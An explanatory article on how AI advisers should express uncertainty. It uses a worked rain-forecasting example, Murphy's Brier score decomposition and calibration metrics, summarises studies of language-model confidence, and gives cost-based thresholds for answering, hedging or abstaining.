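# When an uncertain AI adviser should hedge and when it should commit

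## Two ways an uncertain adviser can fail

An AI adviser is a computer system that people consult before making a decision, such as whether to see a doctor about a rash or whether their lease lets them keep a dog. Most such systems today run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. Like a doctor or a weather forecaster, the system often lacks the evidence to be certain. Each reply contains an answer and some signal of how far to trust it, which may be a number ("80% likely"), a phrase ("I think"), or a flat tone of assertion.

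How confident an adviser sounds can mislead people even when its answer is right. If it sounds more confident than its evidence justifies, people act on claims they should have checked. It can also say less than its evidence supports, and people then miss information it could have given them. Fixing one fault can easily cause the other. For example, a developer who penalises only confident mistakes can end up with a model that avoids them by hedging everything.

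### Terms

*Stated confidence* is the probability an adviser gives, as a number or in words, that an answer is right. An adviser who puts the chance of rain at 25% is stating 75% confidence that the day will stay dry.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and frequency. Of all the answers that an adviser gives at 70%, about 70 in 100 should be right, and the same has to hold at 55% and at 95%. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, a study of confidence in language models, write the condition as

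$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The condition concerns a whole record of answers, so one wrong answer at 70% proves nothing. *Overconfidence* is stated confidence higher than the rate at which the adviser is right, and *underconfidence* is stated confidence lower than that rate.

*Sharpness* is how far the stated probabilities spread from the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) towards 0 and 1. You can calculate it from the forecasts alone, without knowing the outcomes. *Vagueness* is low sharpness that the adviser's own evidence does not justify. Underconfidence is one form of vagueness, but there is another that a calibration check does not detect.

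In conversation, advisers seldom state their confidence as a number. They *commit* (answer without reservation), *hedge* (answer but mark the answer as uncertain) or *abstain* (give no answer). The hedge "I think so" suits the kind of claim that an adviser gets right two times in three. It is too vague for claims the adviser almost never gets wrong, and overconfident for claims the adviser gets right only half the time. The best response for the person also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

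### Four advisers and a hundred days

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Twenty of the mornings look wet, and it rains on 18 of those days. The other 80 mornings look dry, and it rains on 12 of those days. Four advisers see the same morning signs and know how often it has rained after each kind of morning.

| Adviser | Chance of rain stated on the 20 wet-looking days (actual rate 90%) | Chance of rain stated on the 80 dry-looking days (actual rate 15%) | Verdict |
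|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% | 30% | Calibrated and useless |
| Timid | 60% | 25% | Vague |
| Candid | 90% | 15% | Calibrated and sharp |
| Cocksure | 100% | 0% | Overconfident |

The constant adviser passes the calibration check because it forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, and rain falls on 30% of days. But someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on Tuesday learns no more from this adviser than from an almanac. The adviser saw the signs but left them out of the forecast, and the omission can't be detected from the record of outcomes. Language models can fail in the same way. Finlay and colleagues point out that a model that attaches its average accuracy to every answer can look well calibrated without helping anyone tell which answers are wrong.

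The timid adviser adjusts its forecasts in the right direction, but not far enough. It gives rain a 60% chance on days when rain comes 90% of the time, and dry weather a 75% chance on days that stay dry 85% of the time, so it is underconfident on both. Its forecasts still distinguish the two kinds of day, so a listener who kept records for a season could learn to treat "60%" as 90%, though a newcomer could not. No listener could correct the constant adviser this way, because it gives the same number on both kinds of day.

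The candid adviser's two figures match how often it rains. No adviser who sees only these signs could be sharper and stay calibrated, because nothing in the signs distinguishes the 18 wet-looking days that brought rain from the 2 that did not. Getting closer to 0 and 100 would take new evidence, such as a barometer reading. The candid adviser's listeners will still get wet sometimes, because it rains on 12 of the days with a forecast of 15%, as that forecast implies.

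The cocksure adviser is right on 86 days out of 100, 18 of them wet-looking and 68 dry-looking. The candid adviser would have the same respectable record if its forecasts were rounded to yes or no. The cocksure adviser's fault is claiming certainty. On 12 days it promised dry weather, people left their umbrellas at home, and it rained. On 2 more days, people carried umbrellas they didn't need. This adviser is also the sharpest of the four, so sharpness alone cannot be the goal. Scoring rules, which turn a record of forecasts and outcomes into a single number, can put the candid adviser ahead of the other three.

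### As sharp as possible, subject to calibration

The standard way of combining the two properties comes from weather forecasting. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004) proposed in a short conference abstract, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, that a perfect forecaster maximises sharpness subject to calibration. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) developed the idea in full in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Applied to our advisers, this means first ruling out any who are miscalibrated, then choosing the sharper of the two who remain, the constant one and the candid one. Choosing for sharpness first would select the cocksure adviser.

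To show why a calibration check is not enough, the three statisticians ran a simulation with four forecasters. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a random number for the state of the atmosphere, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster knew the state and issued the right curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and issued the same long-run distribution every time, much as the constant adviser does. The other two knew the state but distorted their forecasts in ways that roughly cancelled out over many rounds. The check measured how much probability each forecast had placed at or below the value that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, these figures spread evenly between 0 and 1.

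All four forecasters passed, near enough. The ranges that they expected to contain the outcome 90% of the time did contain it between 89.5% and 90.7% of the time. Only the widths of the ranges gave them away: 3.29 units on average for the ideal forecaster, 3.62 and 3.68 for the two who distorted their forecasts, and 4.65 for the climatological one. (For a range of values, narrower means sharper.)

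Real data showed a similar pattern. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of predicting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, with 5,136 forecasts from each. The 90% ranges of all three were about equally reliable, covering between 88.4% and 90.4% of outcomes. But the average range was 7.51 metres per second wide for a method that simply carried the latest reading forward, and 5.31 for one that also used nearby weather towers, which added information as the barometer did.

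The principle depends on a strict enough test of calibration. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and an adviser promises rain on 30 days picked at random and dry weather on the other 70. The average forecast matches the overall rate of rain, and the forecasts are as sharp as possible, but they are worthless. Gneiting and colleagues proved that under some weaker definitions of calibration, a forecaster can be sharper than the ideal one. They conjectured that, in general, maximising sharpness subject to calibration leads to the ideal forecast.

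### Honest ignorance

Another adviser works in a windowless room. This adviser knows that it rains on 30 days in 100, sees no signs of the day's weather, and says 30% every day. The forecasts and the record are the same as the constant adviser's, but the windowless adviser has done nothing wrong, because the available evidence supports nothing more specific than 30%.

Whether an adviser is being vague depends on how much evidence it has as well as on what it says. The constant adviser has evidence but leaves it out of its forecasts, the timid adviser understates what its evidence shows, and the windowless adviser has no evidence to report. You can't tell the constant adviser from the windowless one using only a list of forecasts and outcomes. You also need to know something about what evidence each had, or to find another adviser who had the same evidence and forecast better.

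AI companies make this distinction in the documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model, Claude, to avoid conveying beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has", which covers both faults. It also calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice". The label fits an adviser who has something to say but not one who has no idea.

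The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) suggests "I don't know" for when a model has no leading guess, and "I think" or "it might be" for when it has a guess that could well be wrong. Two examples concern MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a fixed procedure computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model may well have memorised it. OpenAI approves of a model that simply gives this hash, and counts "If I remember correctly" in front of the correct hash as a minor flaw. A model is less likely to have memorised the hash of "gremlin", so OpenAI wants it to say that it is not sure and to recommend a tool that computes hashes. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even with "I believe" attached, and a worse one without. In general, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong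 answer, and a confident wrong answer.

### How a language model comes to have a confidence

It is harder to establish what evidence a language model has than what the rain advisers saw. Knowing how developers make a language model helps.

Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which they feed an enormous quantity of text to a neural network, a large web of adjustable numerical connections. For each passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure then adjusts the connections to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the process involves billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months, and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which continues whatever text it receives. It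 assigns a probability to every possible next token, but pretraining does not specifically train it to answer a user's question or to tell the user how sure it is.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train it on chosen examples, such as good replies to questions, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *preference training*, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from human judgement. People compare answers, and usually a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answers they prefer and scores new ones accordingly. For mathematics and code, the reward can instead come from automatically checking whether the answer is right. In its basic form, neither kind of reward measures whether the model's stated confidence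 matches its accuracy.

### Three places to read it

Researchers have devised many ways to estimate a trained model's confidence in its answers. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 of them on medical consultations and groups them by whether they use the probabilities of the words, the agreement between repeated answers, or the model's own statement of its confidence.

As a model writes an answer, it assigns a probability to each token, and a researcher can average these into one confidence figure. One of the measures in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a variant, the probability that the model gives to its answer being true. But the figure depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping every answer fixed and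 changing only the preceding text. The average figure was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The bare-question figure was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, and the original-prompt figure was above it in all 20. Whether a model counts as underconfident or overconfident can therefore depend on which preceding text the researcher chooses.

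Measuring agreement between answers requires no access to the model's internals. A researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness switched on, and counts how often each answer appears. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practitioner's handbook (Roitman, 2026), a model answers "yes, this is spam" on 70 runs out of 100, which suggests a probability of about 70%. The method is expensive because it needs many runs. Roitman calculates that estimating the probability to within 10 percentage points can take 97 runs, and to within 1 point 9,604. Agreement also measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that has absorbed a popular misconception may repeat it on every run.

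The remaining source is the model's stated confidence in its answer, which is normally the only one a user sees. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) presents evidence that stated confidence does more than repeat the word probabilities. The evidence comes from experiments that intervened on the internal workings of models such as Google's Gemma 3 27B. The models formed an assessment while answering, stored it just after the answer, and retrieved it when prompted for their confidence. The stored assessment explained much of the variation in stated confidence that word probabilities did not.

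A model's stated confidence also measures different things depending on when it is given. Finlay and colleagues distinguish confidence stated before the model reasons, which estimates its chance of solving the question, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether its particular answer is right.

Comparing a model's stated confidence with how consistently it answers can help distinguish vagueness from honest ignorance. Suppose a model gives the same answer on 95 runs out of 100, and its answers with that much agreement have been right 95% of the time. If it still tells the user that it isn't sure, it is behaving like the timid adviser, because the agreement across runs justifies more confidence than it expresses.

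## Measuring vagueness and overconfidence separately

The *Brier score* summarizes a record of forecasts in one number, the average squared difference between the stated chance of rain and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). A lower score is better, and an adviser gets the best expected score by stating what it believes. Over the hundred days, the candid adviser scores 0.12, the cocksure one 0.14, the timid one 0.146 and the constant one 0.21.

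The candid adviser ranks first, but the scores alone don't show what is wrong with the other three. The timid and cocksure advisers score within 0.006 of each other, even though they have opposite faults. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the score into three terms, which can be used to identify each fault.

### Murphy's three terms

Put all the days with the same forecast into one group. For group $k$, let $f_k$ be the forecast chance of rain, $r_k$ the share of the group's days on which it rained, and $w_k$ the group's share of all days. Each rainy day adds $(1-f_k)^2$ to the total and each dry day adds $f_k^2$, so the average within the group is

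$$r_k(1-f_k)^2 + (1-r_k)f_k^2 = (f_k-r_k)^2 + r_k(1-r_k).$$

You can check this by multiplying out both sides, which each give $f_k^2 - 2f_kr_k + r_k$. The term $(f_k-r_k)^2$ is zero if the forecast matches the actual rate. The term $r_k(1-r_k)$ remains even then, because days with the same forecast can still turn out differently.

Now average the leftover piece over the groups. Writing $b$ for the base rate of rain,

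$$\sum_k w_k r_k(1-r_k) = b(1-b) - \sum_k w_k(r_k-b)^2,$$

because the average of the $r_k^2$ equals $b^2$ plus the variance of the $r_k$. Putting the pieces together gives Murphy's result:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(r_k-b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k-r_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}.$$

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it in much the same way. It calls the last term "reliability", which is the usual name in weather forecasting but is confusing because a low value is good.

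*Uncertainty* depends only on the weather, so if it rains on 30% of days, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every adviser. *Resolution* is how much the rate of rain differs between the groups, and it lowers the score. *Calibration error* is the penalty for stating probabilities that don't match those rates.

| Adviser | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (always 30%) | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
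| Timid (60% and 25%) | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.026 | 0.146 |
| Candid (90% and 15%) | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Cocksure (100% and 0%) | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For the timid adviser's row, the 20 wet-looking days are one group and the 80 dry-looking days are the other. Resolution is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.3)² = 0.072 + 0.018 = 0.09. Calibration error is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.9)² + 0.8 × (0.25 − 0.15)² = 0.018 + 0.008 = 0.026.

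The constant adviser's only fault is that it has no resolution. It passes a calibration test because the test measures only calibration error, which is zero for this adviser. The timid and cocksure advisers have as much resolution as the candid one, because resolution depends on how an adviser sorts the days into groups, not on the numbers it attaches to them. If you relabelled their groups with the observed rates, both would score 0.12.

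Vagueness can worsen the score in two ways. An adviser that leaves out evidence loses resolution, and one that understates what the evidence shows adds calibration error. Overconfidence adds only calibration error. Because the calibration term squares the errors, it is positive whether the adviser is underconfident or overconfident, so telling the two apart requires a measure that keeps the sign of the error.

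The split also cannot distinguish the constant adviser from the blameless adviser in the windowless room, because both get the same scores. In this example, the candid adviser's resolution provides the missing comparison by showing that the morning signs were worth 0.09.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this method from the Brier score to all proper scoring rules, which are those that give an honest forecast the best expected score. Researchers now also apply the method to language models. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), for example, reports resolution and calibration separately for models' assessments of their own performance.

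### What the usual measures miss

With language models, the event being forecast is usually "this answer is right" rather than "it rains". The stated probability is the model's confidence in its answer, and the base rate is the model's overall accuracy. Most studies report some combination of four other measures.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the commonest. The researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin, the researcher takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, drops the sign, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

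$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

This is Murphy's calibration error with absolute values in place of squares, so it has the same blind spots. It comes to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14 for the timid adviser and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.14 for the cocksure adviser.

A model that copies the constant adviser gets a perfect ECE. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, and states 70% confidence every time. All 1,000 answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE is zero. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that anyone can get the same result from an existing classifier by replacing each of its top probabilities with the classifier's average accuracy.

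Other calibration measures have the same problem. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), an adviser who always states the base rate does at least as well as an honest one on every calibration measure known at the time. Chance is part of the reason. An honest adviser's forecasts fall into several groups, and in a short record each group's outcome rate differs a little from its forecast. An adviser who always states the base rate has a single large group, in which these differences partly cancel.

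The choice of bins can also hide calibration errors. Suppose a model is right on 89% of the answers it marks 81%, and on 81% of the answers it marks 89%. If there are equally many of each, a bin from 80% to 90% shows no error, because average confidence and accuracy are both 85%.

*AUROC* (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") measures how well stated confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random sorting gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In the rain example, there are 30 × 70 = 2,100 ways to pair a rainy day with a dry one. The candid adviser gives the rainy day the higher forecast in 1,224 pairs and the same forecast in 852, so its AUROC is (1,224 + 426) / 2,100 = 0.79. The timid and cocksure advisers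 also score 0.79 because they rank the days in the same order. The constant adviser's score of 0.5 shows that it fails to sort the days, but AUROC depends only on the order of the stated numbers, not their size.

*Calibration bias* is accuracy minus average stated confidence. A positive value means underconfidence and a negative one means overconfidence. Many papers subtract the other way round, which flips the signs. For the rain advisers, a 25% chance of rain counts as 75% confidence in a dry day. Both advisers are then right on 86% of days, but the timid one's average confidence is 72% and the cocksure one's is 100%.

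| Adviser | ECE | AUROC (rainy against dry days) | Calibration bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Timid | 0.14 | 0.79 | +0.14 |
| Candid | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Cocksure | 0.14 | 0.79 | −0.14 |

AUROC and calibration bias together separate all four advisers, which no single column does. The pair can still fail on a messier record, because calibration bias is an average and errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model states 80% on easy questions and gets 95% of them right, then states 70% on hard questions and gets 55% right. With equal numbers of each, its bias is zero, although both stated figures are off by 15 points.

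*Coverage* applies to answers that are quantities, and is the share of a model's ranges that contain the true value. If a model says it is 95% sure of each range, about 95% of the ranges should contain the true value. *CausalDS* (2026) asked AI agents to estimate the size of causal effects from data and give 95% ranges. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a coverage of 46%. Across all the models, about 72% of the ranges that missed were centred close enough to the truth but were too narrow, which means the models overstated the precision of decent estimates.

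Coverage is a good measure of this kind of overconfidence but a poor measure of vagueness. In the simulation by Gneiting and his colleagues, the forecaster who ignored the state of the atmosphere achieved the same coverage as the ideal one, but with much wider ranges. A coverage figure therefore means little without the average width of the ranges.

### Good sorting with bad numbers

These measures can give very different results for the same model, as a recent experiment in mathematics shows. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model stated a probability for each problem and then tried to solve them all. The team removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear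 true-or-false statement, which left 87.

The model solved nine of the 87 problems, or 10.3%, against an average stated probability of 61.7%. Its calibration bias was −51 points, and its ECE was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for a forecast of 50% on every problem. But its AUROC was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and five of the other 70.

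Murphy's split, calculated from the study's five bands of stated probability, gives an uncertainty of 0.093, a resolution of about 0.010 and a calibration error of about 0.267. Most of the score was therefore calibration error, which relabelling the stated probabilities could repair. But resolution was only about a ninth of the uncertainty, which is less than an AUROC of 0.714 might suggest. A mathematician could reasonably use the ranking to choose which problems the model should try first, without expecting it to solve most of them. The model had also left out every problem it rated below 50%, so the experiment can't show how well it recognises hopeless ones.

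A model's stated confidence may also fail to sort right answers from wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. In five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed a lot between models, so a high number mostly reflected which model had produced it.

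### Hedges that people see

In all these studies, researchers asked models for a number, but ordinary users rarely do. They see whatever hedges a model includes unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how informative those hedges are.

The researchers registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers. They tested five open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained network): Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, and Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model received 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with its main subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became a question about which tribe "this chief" led. Two raters set aside refusals and requests for clarification, marked the answers right or wrong, and coded them for hedging.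 Phrases such as "I think" and "might" counted as hedges, but milder qualifiers such as "likely" did not.

The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedges were too rare to separate right answers from wrong ones well. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and the AUROC of the wording was 0.56, barely above chance.

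You can treat "hedged" and "unhedged" as two forecasts and apply Murphy's split. About 44% of the attempted answers were wrong, which gives an uncertainty of 0.247. The difference between the two groups gives a resolution of about 0.008, or 3% of the uncertainty. By comparison, the candid rain adviser's two forecasts removed 43% of the uncertainty about the weather.

The wording was also overconfident. A reader who took unhedged answers as settled would have been wrong two times in five. Even "I think" was too confident for the hedged answers, since it suits claims that are right about two times in three and only 36% of those answers were right.

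A model that answers an incomplete question has to guess what the question is about. The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of these questions and answered the rest. Their error rate rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0% on incomplete ones. They hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions and 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete ones, a difference that chance could explain. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption about it.

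Several design choices probably made the results look worse. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and they turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. Fourteen questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. The study included no leading proprietary models. It also doesn't establish whether the weak sorting came from vagueness or honest ignorance, because the service that ran the models returned no word probabilities to compare with the wording.

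### One model, both faults

The same model can be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recalling particular words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

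Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions and slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. It was right 55.3% of the time overall, and its Brier score was 0.367. If it had stated 55% every time, it would have scored a better 0.247. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, yet it tied for the best score among the models, 0.103. On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options, although they were right far more often than that. They apparently had some evidence about which option was likelier but didn't reflect it in their stated confidence.

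Difficulty explains much of this pattern. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) varied a task's difficulty and kept everything else the same. They told 11 models from 2024 and 2025 a person's sex and current age, then asked each model to guess the age at death and state the probability that its guess was within a given number of years of the truth. They used US life tables to find the real probability. For guesses within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, and the real probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%.

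Psychologists call this the *hard–easy effect*, and it appears in people too. Confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The constant adviser, who says 30% every day, has a stronger form of the same fault, overstating the chance of rain on dry-looking mornings and understating it on wet-looking ones. The same model will therefore appear overconfident on a test of hard questions and may appear underconfident on a test of easy ones.

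The effect was much weaker in the models that reason at length before answering. On the life-table questions, their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

Later models' calibration still varies by task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both got 97.1% right on an easy chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9%, less than a point too high, and Fable 5 stated 89.3%, about eight points too low. On the open problems in geometry, the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol was 51 points overconfident. The comparison is imperfect because the model stated its confidence before attempting the geometry problems, when it had no answer to assess.

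*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested how well several models built to return a decision with a probability could spot false statements in AI-written text. The set of texts accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model for only 15%. A developer who measures a model's bias on one kind of question and subtracts it from the model's confidence on all questions can therefore make that confidence less accurate on another kind.

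## Choosing to answer, hedge or abstain

A calibrated adviser that is 80% sure of an answer still has to decide whether to state it flatly, mark it as uncertain, or withhold it. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For example, 80% confidence is enough to answer a pub quiz question flatly, but it is far too low for stating the dose of a medicine.

### The confidence threshold

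Start with an adviser that can only answer or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs $L$ points. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)L = p(1+L) - L.$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The right-hand side is the *confidence threshold*. It is 50% if the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer ($L = 1$), 75% if the penalty is three times the reward, and 90% if it is nine times the reward. If there is no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero and every guess is worth making.

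C. K. Chow, an engineer working on machines that read printed characters, published a version of this rule in 1957 and analysed it further in 1970. Chow's machine had a "reject option", so it could decline to identify a smudged letter. In the simplest version, the penalty is 0 for a correct reading, 1 for an error and some amount $t$ in between for a rejection. The machine should then reject a letter when the probability of its best reading is below $1-t$. This is the same threshold as in the points game, where abstaining leaves the adviser 1 point short of a correct answer and an error leaves it $1+L$ short. Rescaling those losses so that an error counts as 1 gives $t = 1/(1+L)$, and so $1-t = L/(1+L)$.

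Breaking the rule loses more points on average the further $p$ is from the threshold. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that the expected loss is $(1+L)$ times that distance, whether the mistake is answering or abstaining. With $L = 3$, answering at 60% loses 0.6 points on average compared with abstaining, and abstaining at 90% loses the same amount compared with answering.

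A wrong confidence figure therefore does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time but believes it is right 80% of the time. With $L = 3$ it still answers and loses nothing, but with $L = 9$ it abstains and gives up an average of half a point per question.

Scoring abstention at zero assumes that a user who gets no answer loses nothing. If the user instead loses $a$ points, the threshold for answering becomes $(L-a)/(1+L)$. With $L = 3$ and $a = 0.5$, it falls from 75% to 62.5%.

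### What each failure costs the user

The points so far go to the adviser, but the forecasts also affect the user. For example, a market trader who receives the rain forecasts over the hundred days can hire a cover for the stall for 20 a day. Rain on an uncovered stall ruins 100 worth of stock. If the chance of rain is $q$, leaving the stall uncovered costs $100q$ on average, so hiring the cover is cheaper on average when $q$ is above 20%. In general, the user's threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Meteorologists call this the cost–loss model.

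The constant adviser says 30% every day, and the timid one never goes below 25%. A trader who believes either of them hires the cover on all 100 days and pays 2,000. A trader who believes the candid or the cocksure adviser hires it only on the 20 wet-looking days, which costs 400. Rain on 12 of the dry-looking days ruins 1,200 worth of stock, bringing the total cost to 1,600.

Now suppose the cover costs 10, so it is worth hiring when the chance of rain is above 10%. The candid adviser gives 15% on dry-looking days, so the trader hires the cover on all hundred days and pays 1,000. The vague advisers lead to the same total. But a trader who believes the cocksure adviser's 0% leaves the stall uncovered on the 80 dry-looking days, and the total rises to 1,400.

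| Daily cost of the cover | Constant | Timid | Candid | Cocksure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 70 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| 95 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,100 |

The timid and cocksure advisers harm different traders, because a wrong probability costs a trader money only when their threshold lies between the stated figure and the right one. When the timid adviser says 25% instead of 15%, traders with thresholds between the two pay for covers they don't need. When it says 60% instead of 90%, those with thresholds between 60% and 90% go without covers they do need. The cocksure adviser, who says 0% and 100%, harms traders with thresholds below 15% or above 90%.

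A low threshold means that protecting against a loss is a small burden compared with the loss itself. Many medical decisions are like this, because calling a pharmacist takes little effort and a dangerous combination of drugs could do great harm. Overconfidence is especially harmful there, since people who are wrongly told that a combination is safe won't make the call.

The candid adviser is at least as good as the others in every row, so a developer who knows nothing about the users' costs can still prefer it. (One way to build a proper scoring rule is to average such costs over users with many different thresholds.) The comparison assumes that traders believe each forecast as stated. A trader who had learned to read the timid adviser's 60% as 90% would lose nothing by listening to it.

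### When a hedge is useful

A forecaster could describe a dry-looking day by saying "it will be dry" or "there's a 15% chance of rain". The trader whose cover costs 20 leaves the stall uncovered after either forecast, so the hedge is worth nothing to that trader. The trader whose cover costs 10 hires it only after the second forecast, which saves an average of 5 a day.

The same test applies in conversation. Suppose a tenant asks whether their lease lets them keep a dog, and the adviser is 85% sure that it does. If the tenant is about to bring home a puppy, hearing about the doubt may lead them to call the landlord, which takes five minutes and could prevent a painful dispute. If the tenant is just curious, the hedge makes little difference.

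A fixed disclaimer doesn't help users decide which answers to check. If an adviser ends every reply with a reminder that it can make mistakes, the reminder is the same whether the answer is 55% or 99% likely to be right. An adviser that gives the same probability in every forecast has the same defect.

Often the adviser doesn't know what the user stands to lose. A best guess with a probability attached then serves more people than an abstention does, because each person can apply their own threshold. Abstaining leaves the user with only what they already knew. A trader who knows only that it rains on 30 days in 100 pays the totals in the "Constant" column, which are never lower than those in the "Candid" column and are often higher. Someone who uses probabilities sensibly can't expect to lose by hearing an honest one, because they can always ignore it.

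Abstaining can still be better than giving an overconfident answer. With the cover at 10, the trader does better with no forecast (1,000) than with the overconfident one (1,400). An adviser therefore has more reason to abstain if it can say only "rain" or "dry" rather than "15%", or if its answer goes straight into a form or computer program that has no field for uncertainty. In those cases the adviser has to apply a threshold on the user's behalf, so it needs at least a rough idea of $L$.

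### Asking a question or looking something up

An unsure adviser can often find out more before it answers. The value of doing so is the expected loss from acting now minus the expected loss from acting after learning more.

On a dry-looking morning, the trader whose cover costs 20 should leave the stall uncovered, at an expected cost of 15. If the trader knew for certain whether it would rain, they would hire the cover only on the 15% of such mornings that turn wet, at an average cost of 3, so certainty is worth 12. On a wet-looking morning, the trader hires the cover anyway for 20. Certainty would lower the average cost only to 18, so it is worth 2. Its value would peak at 16 on a morning with a 20% chance of rain, when hiring the cover and going without it have the same expected cost.

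Real sources are less than certain. Suppose the trader has a barometer that is right 90% of the time, in both wet and dry weather. On a dry-looking morning, a reading of "dry" lowers the chance of rain from 15% to about 2%, and a reading of "rain" raises it to about 61%. The trader hires the cover only after a reading of "rain", and the average cost falls from 15 to 5.9. On a wet-looking morning, even a reading of "dry" leaves a 50% chance of rain, so the trader hires the cover whatever the barometer shows. Consulting it is then worth nothing, because information, like a hedge, has value only if it could change what someone does.

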